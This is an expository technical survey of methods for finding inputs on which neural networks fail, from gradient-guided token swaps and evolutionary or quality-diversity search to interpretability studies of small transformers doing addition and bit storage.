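An expert who starts from a concept can predict failures on positions that no program has seen, and often knows the right answer without using a stronger program to check. A chess player who understands a fortress can create many test positions by adding or removing pieces without changing the reason for the draw. Wu could test his suspicion about rings on programs that other people had trained. An explanation of a failure also suggests a repair, such as the ladder input, and trying the repair tests the explanation.

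Hand-picked positions, like any that an adversary chooses, can't show how often a program fails in ordinary play. Selection can also mislead in other ways. Zahavy and colleagues also used a set of puzzles that Stockfish 15 had failed with a short search. The solutions had been checked with Stockfish, so it is unsurprising that Stockfish 15 solved 99.9% of the puzzles when given 20 minutes.

Experts also leave no record of the ideas they never thought to test. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness with rings before their attack. Large rings rarely matter in games between people, so players had little reason to try them.

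## Searching discrete inputs when gradients do not help

A computer can try thousands of inputs that no expert would think of, but it needs a way to choose them. For pictures, it can use the gradient, which gives how fast the victim's error grows as each pixel gets brighter. The adversary shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The shifts are small enough that the correct label stays the same.

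### Why the method breaks down for symbols

Sums, formulas and chess games consist of symbols, which can't be changed slightly. A network usually receives each symbol as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the symbol. Replacing a 7 with an 8 moves the 1 by one place. A gradient still exists, but it describes the effect of making a symbol slightly less 7 and slightly more 8, and no valid input contains such a symbol.

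The gradient can also give a wrong estimate of the full swap's effect. Suppose the victim's loss, which grows as its answer gets worse, changes by $2t - 3t^2$ when the input contains a share $t$ of the new symbol. The slope at $t = 0$ is 2, so the gradient predicts that the swap will raise the loss by 2, but at $t = 1$ the loss has fallen by 1. If the input were a picture, the adversary could stop at $t = 0.1$, where the loss is still higher than at the start.

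Many swaps also make the test invalid. Changing one symbol can leave a formula with an unclosed bracket, and changing one move in a chess game can make a later move illegal. In arithmetic, nearly every swap changes the correct answer. The loss still compares the victim's output with the old answer, so if the victim correctly gives the new one, the swap looks like a successful attack.

An adversary with black-box access sees only the victim model's outputs, so it cannot compute the model's gradients. Even with full access, a program's tree search or a yes-or-no check of the answer provides no useful gradient.

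### Swaps guided by the gradient

A partial remedy is to use the gradient only to rank swaps, as Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) did in *HotFlip*. If position $i$ holds symbol $a$, the estimated effect of replacing it with $b$ is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where $J$ is the loss and $x_i^{(a)}$ is the entry for symbol $a$ at that position. Running the network once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every possible swap. A sum of two 10-digit numbers has 20 × 9 = 180 single-digit swaps, so measuring the exact effects would take 180 runs.

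The adversary can use beam search to combine several swaps. It applies the most promising swaps separately, keeps a fixed number of the resulting texts (the beam), computes new gradients for each, and repeats.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The adversary could change up to 10% of the characters, but each altered word had to be one that wasn't already in the vocabulary. Using beam search with a width of ten, the adversary fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even counting only wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label an article about Soweto as science and technology instead of world news. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

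Swapping whole words was much harder. The new word had to be close in meaning and the same part of speech, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer. Under these and some other restrictions, the method produced only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The method therefore works best where most edits don't change the correct answer, which is rarely true of sums or formulas.

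*OutFlip* (2021) reuses the ranking, with similar restrictions, to generate requests that a classifier isn't meant to handle. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes universal triggers, phrases that researchers optimise using one model's gradients and that can also fool other models. An adversary who can't read the victim's weights may therefore be able to find an attack on a different model and try it on the victim.

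For addition, an adversary could make each of the top-ranked swaps, recompute the sum with a calculator and run the victim on the new problem. This catches swaps that the gradient ranked too high, but misses those it ranked too low to be tried.

### Listing boundary cases

The easiest alternative to using gradients requires only the rule that defines the task and access to the victim's outputs. The tester finds the places where the rule's behaviour changes, writes an input for each, and compares the victim's outputs with the oracle's.

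In a 10-digit sum, a carry can start in any of the nine rightmost columns and cross a run of nines of any length that fits to the left of that column. That gives 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 combinations of starting column and length. If the tester writes one sum for each combination, the five-column adder fails on the 15 sums whose run is at least five columns long. Random testing takes about 44,000 sums on average to produce one failure.

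Such a list covers only the boundaries someone thought of, and it grows quickly when several features can combine. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents a method for testing applications built on language models, gives an example with eight features of a request, such as its content and its share of misspellings. If each feature has five values, there are $5^8$, or 390,625, combinations.

### Random sampling within a family

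When the list gets too long, the tester can write a template with blanks, fill the blanks at random, and check the victim's answers, then repeat this with other templates. This again needs only the victim's outputs and an oracle that is practical to run thousands of times.

*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) used this method on a network that integrates formulas, which means finding a formula whose derivative is the original. On three ordinary test sets, at least one of the network's ten best guesses had been correct for 95.6%, 99.5% and 99.6% of the problems.

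The researchers then tried simple templates whose constants were whole numbers up to 100. The network integrated every formula of the form $k_1 \ln(k_2x)$ correctly. But when cosine, sine, tangent or the exponential function replaced the logarithm, its first guess was wrong in 24% to 30% of cases, and all ten guesses were wrong in 17% to 21%. These problems mainly require dividing one number by another, and school calculus covers all of them.

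Sums were even harder for the network. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so anyone who can integrate two formulas can integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues took powers of $x$ that the network integrated correctly and added them in pairs. Its first guess was wrong for 85% of the pairs. For example, it integrated $x^{209}$ and $x^{764}$ correctly but gave $\frac{1}{205}x^{205}$ for their sum.

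Sampling shows which families are difficult and gives an error rate for each, but it doesn't use the failures it finds to choose later samples. If only one formula in a million fails, each new sample still has only a one-in-a-million chance of finding a failure. Sampling also never finds failures outside the chosen templates.

### Greedy choice by a score

In a greedy search, the adversary starts with an input the victim handles correctly, tries many small edits and keeps the one that scores best. It repeats this from the edited input until the victim fails or no edit improves the score. In chess, for example, an adversary can look one move ahead for positions where a model is likely to make an illegal move.

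The adversary needs a score that improves before the victim fails. If the score measures only whether the victim's answer is right, and the nearest failure is two digit changes away, all 180 single-digit changes get the same score and the adversary can't tell which to keep. Someone who suspects a problem with carries could instead score each input by the longest run of nines that a carry crosses, which can grow one column at a time.

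The probability the victim gives its own answer is another common choice when the adversary can see it. Low confidence may suggest that a failure is near, but it isn't a reliable guide. Welleck and colleagues found that on simple problems where none of the integrating network's 500 best guesses was correct, the network still gave its first guess an average probability of 94%. An adversary looking for inputs that made the network unsure would have passed over these problems.

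A greedy search can also get stuck at an input that no single edit improves, even though two edits together would cause a failure. Keeping several candidates at once, as in beam search, helps with this but doesn't necessarily lead to new kinds of failure. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a beam search that reworded 241 multiple-choice questions that a Qwen language model had answered correctly. The search ranked rewordings by a score computed from the model's internal states, which was fixed in advance using what earlier failures had in common. Over three rounds, the search found failing questions at a higher rate, but it found no new type of rewording that reliably caused failures, which isn't surprising because the score was fitted to old failures.

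### Evolving formulas that a network can't integrate

An evolutionary search keeps a whole population of inputs, alters them at random and uses the most successful ones as parents for the next round. Welleck and colleagues built one called SAGGA to find failures of the integrating network. It represents each formula as a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and numbers or $x$ at the ends. In its standard setting, it works as follows:

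1. Start with the formulas $1$, $x$, $x+1$ and $x^2+x+1$.
2. Produce 1,000 altered formulas. An alteration replaces part of a tree with a number, with $x$ or with another operation, or adds a new term such as $3x^2$. Since it changes whole parts of the tree, the result is always a well-formed formula.
3. Give each formula to the network, and use the algebra program SymPy to differentiate the network's answer. If subtracting the original formula doesn't leave zero, the network has failed.
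4. Give each failure a score (its fitness) of one divided by the length of the formula, so that short failures score highest. Correct answers score zero. Save the best failures in an archive.
5. Sort the candidates into ten groups of similar formulas and take the highest-scoring members of each group as the 100 parents of the next round. Stop when the archive holds 1,000 failures.

The check in step 3 takes little compute because differentiating is much easier than integrating. The adversary can generate a problem without first solving it. SymPy's checks are imperfect, though. They sometimes take too long, and the researchers counted the answer as correct when that happened. SymPy can also fail to detect that a complicated expression equals zero. The researchers excluded one class of functions that it handled badly.

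In one experiment, SAGGA could change only the numbers in nine simple polynomials and related formulas. It found 1,000 failures in four rounds of about four minutes each on one graphics processor. The network integrates $2x^{42}+21$ correctly but fails on $2x^{42}+22$. The derivative of its answer to the second is $2x^{42}+\frac{938}{43}$, whose last term is about 21.8 instead of 22. The two formulas are a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ in one small respect and of which the model gets only one right.

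The network even fails to integrate some plain numbers. The integral of a constant $k$ is $kx$, and the network gets this right for −103. For −104, it writes $x^2+2x-(x+25)^2$, which simplifies to $-48x-625$. A network that had learned the rule would not need such a complicated expression. Welleck and colleagues also found little evidence that the network gave correct answers a higher probability but the method for generating its guesses missed them. For 92% of the wrong first guesses on one ordinary set of problems, the network gave the correct answer a lower probability than the wrong one.

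When the researchers allowed every kind of alteration, some of the failures were unfair. SAGGA produced formulas such as $-100x^x$, whose integral can't be written with standard functions, and $169\sin(4x)/x$, whose integral needs a special function absent from the network's training data. Any answer to the first counts as a failure, so the search is rewarded for leaving the domain being tested.

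The same thing happened when they tried to keep SAGGA close to ordinary test problems, because they measured closeness by how similar the formulas were as text. SAGGA changed $\tan(x)$ in one problem to $\tan(17x^2)$, which looks similar but has no integral in standard functions. An adversary can avoid this by differentiating a formula to create each problem, so that an answer always exists.

It is also unclear how much the evolution contributed. A standard run needed only three rounds of 1,000 formulas to collect 1,000 failures, so at least a third of the candidates failed. With failures this common, altering formulas at random might have worked nearly as well. Selection should matter more when failures are rare, provided that inputs the victim almost gets wrong score differently from inputs it handles easily. In SAGGA they score the same, because every correct answer scores zero.

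Evolutionary searches often get stuck when the descendants of one successful input take over the population. SAGGA's groups are meant to prevent this by keeping parents of different kinds.

### Quality-diversity search: MADRID

Quality-diversity search looks for failures that are varied as well as severe. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible inputs into cells according to features that the tester chooses. Each cell stores the worst failure found so far with those features. The search picks a stored input at random, alters it, and tests the model on the result. It stores the new input in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a milder failure. A severe failure therefore can't displace milder ones in other cells, and altering a mild failure can produce a worse one in a neighbouring cell.

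*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies this method, called MADRID, to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and outperformed earlier programs by a large margin. Each test is a starting arrangement of 20 players and the ball. Unlike symbols, these positions can change by small amounts, but the simulator gives no gradient from them to the goals that follow.

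The researchers had no perfect player to serve as an oracle, so they compared TiZero with 51 reference players: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. The score is an estimate of TiZero's regret, the amount by which another player does better from the same start:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

Here $V(A,B)$ is 1 if $A$ scores the first goal against $B$, −1 if $B$ does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. A positive regret means some other player did better in the same situation. Perfect play might do better still, so the true regret can be larger.

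MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas by the position of the ball and keeps a separate grid for each reference player, for a total of 8,160 cells. In each step, it shifts the players and ball in a stored arrangement by random amounts and plays out the new arrangement four times. A run of 5,000 steps took about eight and a half days.

TiZero did slightly better than the reference players on average when starting arrangements were random. But in about 90% of the arrangements that MADRID collected, a nominally weaker player did better than TiZero. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a search that kept the grid but filled it with random arrangements instead of altering stored ones. It did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, which is good evidence that altering stored arrangements helped.

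The researchers then watched the worst cases and described eleven kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and could fail to stop an attacker who moved slowly.

They conclude from the offside passes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. The passes are mistakes, and the reference players avoided them. But the starting arrangements don't have to resemble anything that occurs in a match, so the passes are stronger evidence that TiZero doesn't play well from every position than that it mishandles offside in normal play.

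Four repetitions are also few for a game with this much chance. Suppose a reference player and TiZero each score in half of their attempts from some position and never concede. In 1 of every 256 comparisons, the reference player will score all four times while TiZero never scores. Because MADRID keeps the highest estimate in each cell, it tends to collect such lucky results. Replaying the stored arrangements several more times would show which failures are real.

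The grid also preserves variety only in the features that define it. When two different mistakes happen with the ball in the same area, they fall in the same cell, and the grid keeps only one. Ball position is a poor guide to the type of mistake, so the researchers had to find the eleven types by watching.

Searching for more varied failures usually means finding fewer of them. *STELLAR* describes an evolutionary search that found many more failing inputs than random search, but its successor, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), reports that this search kept returning to the areas with the most failures. Adding diversity as a goal reduced the number of failures and increased the number of failure types in all five applications tested. This is a good tradeoff for someone who wants to know which concepts a model lacks.

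When each test takes a lot of time or compute, it helps to skip inputs that are unlikely to cause failures. *FATE-VLA* (2026) trains a second model to predict failures of robot-control models and combines its predictions with a preference for varied tests. On four robot-control models, this method found more failures, and more varied ones, than random testing or a search for variety alone. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to similar models, varying features such as the positions of objects and cameras. It excludes the most extreme environments, which helps keep the tests fair.

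### Language models that propose tests

All of these searches need someone to define the edits, templates or features in advance. A language model can propose whole new tests instead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends the evolutionary approach to prompts for language models, including questions that test their knowledge. Other work searches for irrelevant sentences that make a model fail on a reasoning problem.

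*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model as a scientist to study another. The scientist sees some earlier tasks, proposes a new type of task, and writes instructions and code for scoring the answers. It discards proposals that are too similar to existing tasks. Otherwise, the second model attempts the task several times and the result goes into an archive.

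With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. In one failed task, GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word, and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but left "Dog" in place.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid, but the share could be much lower among the tasks GPT-4o failed. If GPT-4o solved 80% of the valid tasks and failed every invalid one, invalid tasks would make up about 30% of its failures. GPT-4o also judged the results for tasks without a single correct answer. The automatic scores agreed less well with people's judgements on very difficult tasks, where a tester most needs a reliable oracle.

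Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, address this by using only questions with answers that can be checked. A language model writes each question and can search the web or run code to establish the answer. The search switches between a broad mode, which looks for topics it hasn't covered, and a local mode, which makes small changes to an earlier question, such as replacing a name. To decide which earlier question $v$ to build on, it uses the score

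$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $N(v)$ is the number of new questions that have come from $v$ and its descendants, $E(v)$ is how many of them the victim got wrong, and $N(u)$ is the corresponding number for the question $u$ that $v$ came from. The first term favours questions that have led to many failures, and the second favours those the search has hardly tried. Suppose $N(u) = 12$ and $\beta = 0.5$. A question with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.85, and one with a single failure in two attempts scores 1.06, so the search tries the second one next.

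Twelve language models got between 31% and 90% of the resulting questions wrong, depending on the model and the starting questions. None of the twelve is among the strongest models of late 2026. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use. There is no human baseline, and many of the questions may simply require obscure knowledge.

ProbeLLM's analysis of the failures is more useful for finding missing concepts. It groups them by the question and by a description of the error, then selects typical failures from each group and some at its edge. It pairs each failure at the edge with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, and a language model uses these pairs to describe what goes wrong and where it stops going wrong. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the failures ProbeLLM found formed ten groups, while failures on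 existing tests formed four. Some of the extra groups may reflect new topics instead of new kinds of error, because the grouping also depends on the question.

The model that proposes the tests limits this kind of search. The search won't produce a test that the model can't conceive of, and a wrong answer from the model can be treated as the correct one. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so it could miss a mistake in its own question when judging. Web searches and code reduce this risk, and Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and judgements.

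### Choosing a method

It makes sense to start with a short list of boundary cases, because testing them takes little effort and any failures can help guide later searches. More intensive searches are worthwhile when failures are rare or nobody knows which features matter. If a failure appears only after a long series of well-chosen moves, as in Go, the adversary may have to be a trained player itself.

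| Method | Access to the victim | Affordable oracle cost | What the domain must provide | How it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps | Weights, or a similar model's weights | Low to moderate; only the shortlist needs checking | Swaps that stay valid and rarely change the answer | The estimate ranks a harmful swap too low |
| Boundary list | Outputs | High; even checking by hand works | A known rule with clear boundaries | Nobody thinks of the relevant boundary |
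| Sampling within families | Outputs | Low | Templates with blanks to fill | Failures are rare or outside the templates |
| Greedy choice | Outputs and a graded score | Low | Small valid edits and a score that improves before a failure | No single edit improves the score |
| Evolutionary search | Outputs; a graded score helps | Low | Random alterations that keep inputs valid | One kind of failure takes over |
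| Quality-diversity search | Outputs; a graded score helps | Low to moderate; higher if a second model predicts failures | Features that separate different kinds of failure | Different failures share a cell |
| Proposals by a language model | Outputs | Moderate | Answers that code or reliable sources can check | The proposing model has the same blind spots or writes invalid tests |

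## Counterexamples in arithmetic and algorithmic tasks

Small transformers trained on a single exact task are good subjects for this kind of testing because a short program can check every answer and the networks are small enough for researchers to trace how they compute. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads text as a series of tokens, which in most of these experiments are single characters. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the rest of the layer combines what has arrived at each token. Someone who knows which tokens a network uses can often predict, without a search, which inputs it will get wrong.

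### An addition circuit that covers three columns

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model outputs the answer from left to right, so it must produce the first digit right after the equals sign.

Quirke and Barez found that the three heads cover three neighbouring columns. For a middle digit of the answer, one head supplies the last digit of that column's total. Another indicates whether the next column to the right sums to less than nine, exactly nine, or more than nine. The third indicates whether the column to the right of that one produces a carry. These signals have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and the rest of the layer turns each combination into a digit, though Quirke and Barez didn't confirm this last step by experiment.

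On sums without carries, replacing the output of the column's own head with its average value raised the network's loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Disabling all the heads at one step usually made only one digit of the answer wrong, which suggests that the network works out each digit separately, without passing information from one to the next.

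This analysis predicts that the network will fail on 445 + 555. The units column produces a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns both sum to nine. The thousands digit should be 1, but the heads reach only the tens and hundreds, which don't indicate a carry. The researchers' written-out version of the algorithm gives 0 instead of 1,000. When they tested the network on sums of this kind, its loss was high, even though they had added extra examples of them to the training data.

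The network is a real counterpart of the imagined adder that checks five columns, except that it checks two. The same calculation as before gives its expected error rate on random five-digit sums:

$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^2 = 1.35\%$$

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that a one-layer model of this type got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, or 1.26%. That is close to the prediction if the sums were random, but the paper doesn't state whether they were.

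However, the follow-up describes the one-layer method as checking only one column, and gives 0901 as its answer to 555 + 446. This example favours the one-column description, since a network that checks two columns would write 0001. But the network's error rate favours the two-column description, because checking only one column would produce errors in about 17% of random sums. Running the network on a few dozen sums like 555 + 446 should show which description is right, since the two methods produce different wrong answers.

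Testing a list of boundary cases would also have exposed this network's failure, without anyone looking inside it. Knowing the circuit lets the researchers predict how long a run of nines has to be before the network fails, and which wrong digit it will then write. The circuit also suggests a reason for the failure, which the researchers could test by changing the network.

### Adding a second layer

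Quirke and colleagues tried to fix this by training on more sums with long runs of nines, which made a one-layer network learn faster but didn't lower its final loss. Adding attention heads to the single layer didn't help either, nor did adding a second layer with only two heads. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. The one-layer network apparently couldn't carry a result across many columns, however many examples it saw.

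They then trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both. They made difficult cases more common in 60% of the training data, for example by changing digits so that more columns summed to nine. They tested each model on a million questions. The two-layer addition models for 5 to 13 digits made at most three errors each, while the 14-digit model made 199 and the 15-digit model made 10. Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten errors.

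The method that the researchers identified in the accurate models works from left to right and delays decisions it can't yet make. It gives each column one of three values: 1 if the column produces a carry, 0 if it doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it sums to nine. The units column has no incoming carry, so it is never uncertain. Two neighbouring values, with $X$ from the column further left, combine by the rule

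$$\text{combine}(X, Y) = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } X = U \\ X & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens each sum to 9, so both are U, and combining them gives U. The units sum to 13, so their value is 1. Combining U with 1 gives 1, so the answer starts with 1. This rule is correct for a run of nines of any length, so it is a general procedure for addition.

Swapping parts of the networks' internal state between two sums gives good evidence that they use this method. Changing only the carry that decided a digit changed that digit and no others. In a five-digit model, the researchers also kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the rest with average values. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, or 62% with a harsher kind of replacement. It retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components instead. The researchers ran the most detailed tests on only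 four models. The evidence for the other accurate models is weaker because it comes mainly from an automated search for the components that the method requires.

The low error rates are weaker evidence than they seem that the models can handle long runs of nines. If the test sums were random, only about three in a million 13-digit sums would contain a carry that crosses six or more columns, and about one in four million would contain a carry that crosses seven. A network that failed on every run of seven nines would probably still get a perfect score. Quirke and colleagues report correct answers to some sums with long runs, such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448, but a fuller test would report results separately for each run length. Each of their models also handles numbers of only one length, so these results don't support claims about longer sums.

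In an even simpler counterexample, an early model wrote −000000 instead of +000000 when it subtracted a number from itself. Two random six-digit numbers are equal only once in a million times, so the researchers dealt with the error by making such problems 0.6% of the training data.

### Remembering one bit

A carry is a single bit that the network has to keep until something changes it. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) isolates the ability to store a bit this way in a task named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit.

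In each sequence, every instruction is followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" means the next bit doesn't matter, and "read" must be followed by the stored bit. In "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the correct next symbol is 0. Carrying in addition works the same way. A column whose digits sum to nine leaves the carry unchanged, and any other column writes a new one.

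Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read". They tested the networks on new sequences of this kind and on two less typical sets. In the sparse set, 98% of the instructions were "ignore", so the network often had to retain a bit over many instructions. In the dense set, only 10% were "ignore", 45% were "write" and 45% were "read", so the stored bit changed often.

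The sparse sequences could occur in training but are extremely rare there. During training, the chance that at least 50 "ignore" instructions came directly before a given read was about $0.8^{50}$, or 1 in 70,000. In the sparse set, it is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. A training run contained roughly four million reads, so the network was trained on about 60 with gaps that long.

Apart from a few networks that hadn't finished learning, the transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary sequences. They did make errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches, on the sparse and dense sets, which each contained about 350,000 reads. Error rates varied widely between networks trained in the same way with different random numbers, and even during a single training run. The networks may also make errors on ordinary sequences, since a perfect result on that test is compatible with an error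 rate of up to about 1 in 9,000.

The errors occurred across gaps of different lengths, including short ones, which makes them harder to predict than the adder's failures on runs of nines. They are still reproducible, because a trained network with no randomness in its output always gives the same answer to the same sequence. Repeating a failed problem can therefore rule out random sampling as the cause of the failure, but it can't show that the failures have anything in common.

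Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do the task, so it isn't too hard for the architecture. They also trained 100 copies of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a stored memory. Each copy had 133,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 19 million in the main transformer, and trained on a twentieth as many examples. All 100 got every test read right. The researchers note that recurrent networks might still fail over much longer gaps.

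#### Why attention slips

An attention head gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the scores can only range from $-s$ to $s$, the largest weight that any of $T$ tokens can receive is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + (T-1)\,e^{-s}}.$$

With $s = 3$, this is 80% for 100 tokens but 29% for 1,000. As the sequence gets longer, more of what the network receives is irrelevant to the latest write. This doesn't always cause an error, because the network can learn to discard what it receives from "ignore" instructions. Older writes are harder to discard because they carry the same kind of information as the latest one, and the dense sequences contain many of them.

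The researchers added a training penalty that pushed each attention head to concentrate on only a few tokens. The networks then made far fewer errors, but their heads sometimes concentrated on the wrong write instruction.

#### What reduced the errors

Training on a mixture that included sparse and dense sequences worked best by a wide margin. In 6 of 25 runs, the network made no errors on any of the test sets. More training on ordinary sequences helped much less, and tended to improve results on sparse sequences but worsen them on dense ones. Larger networks were not consistently better. Randomly blanking out half of the input features during training cut errors on sparse sequences by a factor of about 100. Across more than 10,000 trained transformers, no method reliably removed every error without training on the rare kinds of sequence.

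A set of sequences therefore loses much of its value as a test once a network has been trained on it. Testing the repaired network requires new sequences that stress its memory in other ways, for example with two stretches of frequent writes separated by a long gap.

### Exact shortcuts

A network can skip most of the steps in a computation and still have a general procedure. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, an earlier paper by the same team, studies machines that move between a fixed set of states according to each instruction they receive. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, a shallow transformer can reproduce $T$ steps of such a machine using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with $T$ and is sometimes constant. Ordinary training can find such solutions.

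This is possible because neighbouring instructions can be combined in pairs. "Write 1, ignore" has the same effect as "write 1", and "write 1, write 0" has the same effect as "write 0". Eight instructions become four, then two, then one, so three rounds replace eight steps. Nine rounds are enough for 512 instructions. The rule for combining uncertain carries reduces the number of steps in addition in the same way.

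This kind of shortcut is exact, so no sequence within the length it was built for will expose it. Longer sequences can expose it if the network has too few layers for the extra rounds or if its method depends on positions used in training. Liu and colleagues took a network trained on sequences of length 500 and tested it on a sequence with two writes followed by 800 instructions that changed nothing. Towards the end, its attention shifted from the last write to recent instructions that contained no information about the stored bit.

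Inexact shortcuts can fail at any length, and the best inputs for finding them make a superficial clue disagree with the correct answer. For example, if testers suspect that a network copies the most recent bit, "write 0" followed by many repetitions of "ignore 1" will expose this shortcut. If they suspect that it outputs the most common written bit, they can write 1 many times and then write 0 once before the read.

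### Skills that interfere with each other

Training can also leave a network with partial skills that interfere with each other. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about ten million parameters on addition, multiplication, comparison and sorting, and tracked which parts of each task the networks learned first.

When adding four numbers of up to three digits, the networks learned the thousands digit of the total first and the units digit last. They learned the digits in this order even when they had to write the total starting with the units, as in the school method. Zhao and colleagues attribute this order to which patterns are easy to detect in the training data. A large first digit in one of the numbers makes a large total more likely, but the last digit of one number gives no information about the last digit of the total, because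 the other three numbers are random.

They also replaced the correct thousands digit with a random one in the training data. The networks then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same thing happened when the thousands digit was correct but errors in it didn't count toward the training loss. So learning the thousands digit seems to make the lower ones learnable.

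The order in which a network learns is weak evidence about the method it ends up with, though. The accurate adders that Quirke and colleagues studied also produce the highest digit first, and their method is correct. Sorting gives more direct evidence of a problem. The networks had to sort four numbers of three or four digits each, and they often swapped digits between two numbers rather than just putting the numbers in the wrong order. Given 9312 and 9345, such a network might write 9315 and 9342, because it has learned to rank the digits in each position without learning to keep each number together.

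These errors occur on inputs that a tester can describe in advance, such as numbers with the same leading digits. They are also easy to detect, because every number in a sorted list must also appear in the original list. In the comparison task, as the networks learned to answer "equal" for identical numbers, they briefly got worse at comparing numbers that differed only in the thousands digit. They later learned to do both.

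Zhao and colleagues report that similar behaviour persists in larger and pretrained models, and that having the model write out intermediate steps doesn't remove it.

### Partial rules in pretrained models

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in ordinary text, so there is less reason to expect a clean circuit. Nikankin and colleagues found that these models combine many partial rules, so a model might be weakest where few rules apply or where the rules favour different answers. If one rule covers results from 150 to 180, for example, a tester could try pairs of problems with results on either side of each limit. The researchers also switched off neurons, but errors in a model they damaged don't show that an intact model's errors are concentrated in these places.

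Quirke and colleagues cite a similar result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. An analysis of its internal workings found that it adds by combining memorised sums of digits with an estimate of the total's size. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that their exact method applies to such models.

### Accumulated noise in long calculations

Some errors may occur because a model executes a correct method imprecisely. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested this idea on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which all write out reasoning before they answer. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

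They assume that attention gives slightly wrong weights to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long task. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error passes a threshold $\tau$. The error can point in $q$ different directions, which roughly correspond to the wrong tokens that compete with the right one. In each direction, its size follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma c$, where $c$ is the length of the task. The probability of a fully correct answer is then

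$$a(c) = P\!\left(\chi^2_q < \frac{q}{r c^2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

where $\chi^2_q$ is the sum of the squares of $q$ independent standard normal variables. Only $q$ and $r$ have to be fitted to the data.

With $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. If $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If the model instead made independent slips with a constant probability at each step, and its accuracy at length 50 were also 98%, it would be 96% at length 100 and 93% at length 200. Accumulated noise produces a much sharper drop, which can look as if the model suddenly loses the ability to reason.

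The formula fitted most of the results well. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the prompt gave the models a simple rule for every move, but their accuracy still collapsed on long sequences of moves. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that noise caused the collapse, since the models didn't have to work out a strategy.

Plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear exception, because the model's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers suspect that it uses different methods for different lengths. To test this, they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed series of steps, without mentioning addition. The formula then fitted. This supports their explanation, although the new prompt also changed how much the model wrote.

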